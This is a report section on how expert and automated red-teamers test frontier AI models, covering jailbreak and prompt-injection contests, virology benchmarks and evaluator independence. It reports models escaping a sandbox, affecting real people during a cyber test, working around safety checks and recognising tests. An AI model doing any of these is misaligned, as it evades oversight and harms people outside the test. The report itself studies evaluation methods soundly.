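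Developers also decide which risks to test for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) noted that Anthropic had run no internal or external tests for chemical risk on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, Anthropic was using the two chemical specialists. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among its main risks, along with weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. Experts can find serious problems in a subject only if someone has asked them to examine it or left them free to explore.

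*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing more detail would let other experts check the tests, noting that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure.

### A government test with real victims

Government testers can also get access that ordinary users don't have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on.

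In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic also now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

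### What testers leave behind

The simplest thing a tester can produce is a report of one failure. For instance, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. From such a report, the developer learns what happened, but not how often it happens or whether other failures have the same cause.

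Describing a whole class of failures is more useful, but someone first has to see what the individual cases have in common. The experts who tested Mythos Preview most often complained that it chose complicated plans over simple, practical ones. They also noticed that its speculative predictions sounded as confident as its statements of established fact. Developers can look for both faults in other subjects, just as David Wu could make new training positions once he knew that KataGo misjudged loops of stones.

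Experts also write grading rules. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists had to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published procedure. The graders used a 96-point scheme that listed 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. This prevents a long, mostly correct answer from hiding a fatal mistake. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best protocol had two, so none would have worked.

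The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, so the biologists may have added little. The comparison is rough because there were few runs and the model had extra tools when it worked alone.

Feedback from experts can also become training examples, as it did for Fable 5's classifier. Developers have to keep these examples out of the test set. Otherwise a system may score well because it has learned the test examples, even if it still fails on similar ones.

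Developers can also turn testers' findings into reusable tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI started with requests written by red-teamers, had GPT-4 generate similar ones, and used another program to check whether the system handled them correctly. When testers found that GPT-4o, a model that could speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI built a test for that. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some of which came from human red-teaming. Developers can use one expert's work to test several generations of models this way, but passing such a test is only weak evidence that a model will withstand a new attack, as KataGo's developers found.

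### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is reusable, and models now score far above specialists on it. It asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety produced it, and virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material but include knowledge that could be misused. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images.

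Experts who took the test scored 22.1% on average, and 21.1% on the questions without images. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4% in Anthropic's April results. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On 279 questions, 58% would be about 162 correct answers, compared with about 62 for the average expert.

Virologists can write questions that other virologists usually get wrong because an author can start with a problem they have already solved in the laboratory, while a test-taker has to work out the answer from the question. Reviewers also have an easier task than test-takers if they can see the author's answer and reasoning.

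Even after models overtook the experts' scores, the test still needed its writers' expertise to determine which problems matter in practice, which answers are right and which material is too dangerous to include. The experts who took the test also supplied a human score for comparison. Anthropic treats a score of at least 22.1% as notable. All its recent models score more than twice that, so this benchmark no longer separates them.

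Small differences between the models' scores mean little. In the older version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. After an update, their order reversed, with Opus 5 at 55% and Mythos 5 at 59%. The test has 279 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 58% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

The scores seem to have levelled off below 60%, and it's unclear why. The remaining questions may be extremely hard, or some of the official answers may be wrong or ambiguous. The low human average makes such errors hard to detect, because even a good virologist often disagrees with the official answer. Specialists could recheck the questions on which several strong models choose the same "wrong" answer.

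A high score also doesn't mean that a model can replace a virologist. Mythos 5.1 scored about 2.6 times as high as the experts, but the biologists who worked with it rated its help at a median of 2, one point below the level of a knowledgeable specialist. The test provides a clear question and possible answers, while in open-ended work the biologists had to decide what to ask and whether the reply made sense.

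Expert-made tests can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to stop using SecureBio's test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening. The test's automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, so a score is weak evidence of whether the designs would be biologically viable.

### When experts disagree

In September, two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 3, rating it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Neither the median of 3 nor the average of 2 shows that one expert found the model almost useless.

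The experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so their ratings may have differed partly because it helped some of them more than others, not only because they disagreed about severity. Asking several experts to grade the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

Small panels also make a developer's decision rules less sensitive. Anthropic's April rule for CB-2 required at least three scores of 4, so its two chemical specialists could not have met it alone. Experts may also overrate a model outside their own subject. Several people who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that testers might be missing its errors there.

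### Short tests and rare failures

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It would have needed more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on background knowledge about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

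Longer access can give evaluators better evidence. After a short test of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) directed readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, this assessment estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In its September system card, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling and described METR's findings as consistent with its own view. The later assessment covered newer models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the system card.

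Some failures are too rare for a short test to find reliably. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Even at 0.01%, a tester would have to read about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a case.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

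As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The model might have behaved more safely than usual, or the effect might have been small. The figures also come from automated tests, so the rate may be quite different when human experts ask the questions.

### Who chooses the testers?

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review for METR or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell whether a developer has blocked others.

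Anthropic has since given METR more independence. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six researchers, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't block the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data. METR can publicly object to a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

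Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to invite. It believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, but financial ties can take other forms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least \$1 billion in evaluation over five years. A large business partner may find it harder to publish damaging results than METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 without payment. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

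## Do expert testers still find faults that automated testing misses?

Outside experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI systems to attack their own models. In October 2025, people still did better than automated attackers in the most careful comparison of the two. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an AI attacker that did far better than people on a similar test. Yet experts from the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest model in every round of testing before launch.

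Most of the tests concern jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

### People and machines on the same targets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held a prompt-injection contest with \$20,000 in prizes and gave some of the same scenarios to a search program (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attacks on a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared OpenAI's trained attacker with the entrants in a 2025 contest (*GPT-Red*, 2026). The success rates for that comparison come from OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

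| Study | Target | Human testers | Limit | People's success | Automated success | How they judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and others, with added defences | Over 500 entrants | 800 queries per scenario for the program; people's effort varied | 100% as a group, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Automatic check, with human judges for appeals |
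| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges using various models | 1,674 users | None; the data cover 400 days | 47.6% | 69.5% | A signed token proved that the user had solved the challenge |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | 13% | 84% | OpenAI's copy of the contest's scenarios |

The first comparison covers 29 scenarios. The search program broke 20 of them, and the contestants collectively broke all 29, including the nine the program did not. A fixed set of known attacks broke none.

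However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. In one challenge, only about 0.2% of the contestants' submissions against a version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded. If every submission had that chance independently, contestants would need about 1,500 submissions for a 95% chance of at least one success. The program's results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues thought that several independent runs would help it too. If it had a 69% chance of success on every scenario, a second run would raise that to 90%, though it would gain less if it kept failing on the same scenarios.

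Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about two more scenarios than the program did, and the program did better than the other two people. By that measure, the program was already about as good as a strong contestant in 2025.

In the Dreadnode data, "automated" means that a person used a script for at least some of their attempts. Users chose whether to use one, and those who did may have been more skilled or determined. The researchers also initially labelled every session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure, though someone who solved a challenge immediately counted as a manual success.

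A large part of a script's advantage is persistence, however. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. On a challenge called deeptweak, nine of the roughly 16 people who used automation succeeded, and none of the 17 who worked by hand did. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve in a few minutes.

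GPT-Red learned by self-play against a varied group of defending models, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main models. It can send an attack to the target, read the response and try again. On the contest scenarios, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had no access to the target, and better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red did better still, although it hadn't trained on these scenarios.

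The gap between 84% and 13% is very large, but the 13% appears to be an average over individual human attacks. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any contestant broke it, which gives a much higher number. Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

A developer deciding whether to keep paying human testers needs to know what share of failures only people find. Suppose people succeed on a share $h$ of scenarios and the automated attacker on a share $m$. The share $x$ that only people break must satisfy

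$$\max(0,\,h-m)\;\le\; x\;\le\;\min(h,\,1-m)$$

In the 2025 contest, $h$ was 1 and $m$ was 0.69, so $x$ was 31%. With GPT-Red's figures, $x$ could be from 0 to 13%, so people may have added nothing, or they may have broken most of the 16% of scenarios that GPT-Red missed.

### How long an expert needs

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long experts took to find one in two leading systems released six months apart. In tests concerning biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

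The ratio partly reflects a difference in the experts' tasks, because they broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent an attack for the second. The two systems also don't represent the whole industry. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the team had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

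Experts were still finding faults within a working day in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

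For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also used human experts and outside testers. According to the security company Penligent's account of the model's system card, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

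This is the best recent evidence that experts find faults that a developer's automated search misses. It isn't a second direct comparison with GPT-Red, though, because GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injections and had less practice with jailbreaks. Some of the institute's tests may also have taken place before OpenAI's automated search finished.

FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of the work on KataGo, measures the cost of an attack in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under \$300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The UK institute had broken versions of GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain the different result, or the UK institute's experts may have been better attackers.

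### Will people fall behind as models improve?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from the capability gap between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. A separate model judged the answers, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method for each pair.

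They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The researchers fitted a curve for each target and used the median curve for their forecast:

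$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta\,-\,0.79)}}$$

An attacker that is as capable as its target should therefore get answers to about 31% of the harmful requests. To forecast how human testers would do, the researchers assumed that a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Predicted success for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
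| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The fitted relation has some predictive power, since a curve based on the Qwen2.5 family closely matched results for stronger commercial models that the researchers had left out of the fit. But no people took part in the experiment. The human forecast treats a person as a language model with a particular test score, and it is very sensitive to that score. Raising the person's score from 89.8% to 95% would raise predicted success against a target that scores 95% from 11% to 31%.

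A general test score is also a rough measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might fail if someone trained a model specifically to attack. GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, became a much stronger attacker through such training. The Go program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs is a more extreme case, although Go is a very different task.

Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety. The researchers left these models out of the human forecast. Without them, a target's capability explained 83% of the variation in how easily the strongest attack broke it.

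The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its robustness in data from human attackers. In a public contest, models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

Both results could be true. Panfilov and colleagues gave the same safety instructions to targets ranging from a very small Llama model to OpenAI's o3, so differences in capability stand out more than they would among commercial systems with very different safeguards. But a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer from human attackers. The institute's data are more relevant to that question because the attackers were people.

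Even if the curve is right, it only predicts success within a fixed number of attempts. A person who rarely succeeds in 25 attempts may still succeed when given a week to keep trying and study the failures. Experts could therefore continue to break every system even if human testing becomes less effective as forecast, though it would take them more and more hours.

### New kinds of failure

Most of these studies measure how often an attacker reaches a goal chosen in advance. An automated tester can score very well by producing thousands of examples of one known weakness. Those examples are valuable for training, because a model needs many to learn from, but the score is weak evidence that the tester would find other kinds of weakness.

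*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measures this difference for small open models. Training raised the main attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals.

Models that train against automated attacks have a similar difficulty. According to OpenAI, only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in a user's own messages, still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Wallace and colleagues also held back some successful attacks and whole types of task from the model's training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose hard cases for the second set and some of the grading was unreliable, but the model still did much worse on what it hadn't been trained on.

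Automated attackers used to be poor at inventing methods. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier systems that mostly repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The 2025 search program tried many approaches, but Nasr and colleagues noticed none that was completely new. Panfilov and colleagues noted that people had discovered several strategies that worked on many models and that automated methods didn't naturally produce. They added that people often miss strange-looking inputs that a program can find with access to a model's internal workings.

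GPT-Red has weakened the claim that only people invent attack methods. An early version found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI, and other researchers discovered it independently at around the same time. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6, after training, resisted 95.9%.

However, OpenAI's staff, not GPT-Red, decided what counted as harm. They gave it goals such as stealing private data, chose which text it could change and set the rules for a valid attack. People also chose its three objectives for an attack on a vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, and it achieved all of them.

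Human testers sometimes notice a harm that nobody had listed. Ahmad and colleagues cite testers who heard GPT-4o unintentionally imitate a user's voice. A grader that checked only the words of the reply would probably have missed this. Someone could instruct an AI system to report anything unexpected, but the head-to-head studies above didn't test this, so they don't show whether people are still better at noticing unlisted harms.

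Instructions can also narrow what people look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and automated testers receive, including how automated methods are primed to look for particular harms. If a developer gives experts a list of forbidden answers and pays them for each one they obtain, their job becomes much more like GPT-Red's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual testing as critical for finding new vulnerabilities and ways to attack.

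People can also return to a finding that initially looked worthless. OpenAI reports that testers at CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, found flaws in one of the company's agents but initially thought that security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, which worked about half the time.

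An automated attacker that is rewarded only for complete success might have discarded the original flaws. Nasr and colleagues addressed a similar problem by having another model rate partial progress from 1 to 10, because a pass-or-fail score would have reduced their search to guessing. Such ratings help only if the rating model recognises which failed attempts are promising.

### People who direct automated tools

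Few expert teams work entirely by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which a model refused a dangerous request, then complied after the team's own algorithm sent it thousands of prompts. In February 2026, the institute also introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The hours its experts need may therefore depend heavily on the tools they have built.

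This also weakens the forecast based on the capability gap, which assumes that a human attacker's ability stays fixed. A person who can direct a newer model to attack an older one, or two equally strong models to attack each other, gains stronger tools each year. Their own contribution may shrink to choosing the target, recognising a promising result and deciding when to change direction, much as people redirected the search that found the cyclic attack in Go.

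People are also useful for checking automated results. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out successes of this kind. When OpenAI replayed the 2025 contest's human attacks against GPT-5.6, its grader recorded one success, which human inspection showed to be a grading error.

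There is little evidence on how much better a mixed team does. In the Dreadnode data, people who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. This doesn't mean the manual work did harm, because many people in the mixed group may have written a script only after failing by hand, which would leave that group with harder challenges.

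Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of experts, automated attackers and mixed teams. Such a comparison would give each the same budget and count the kinds of failure each found, including kinds nobody had listed in advance.
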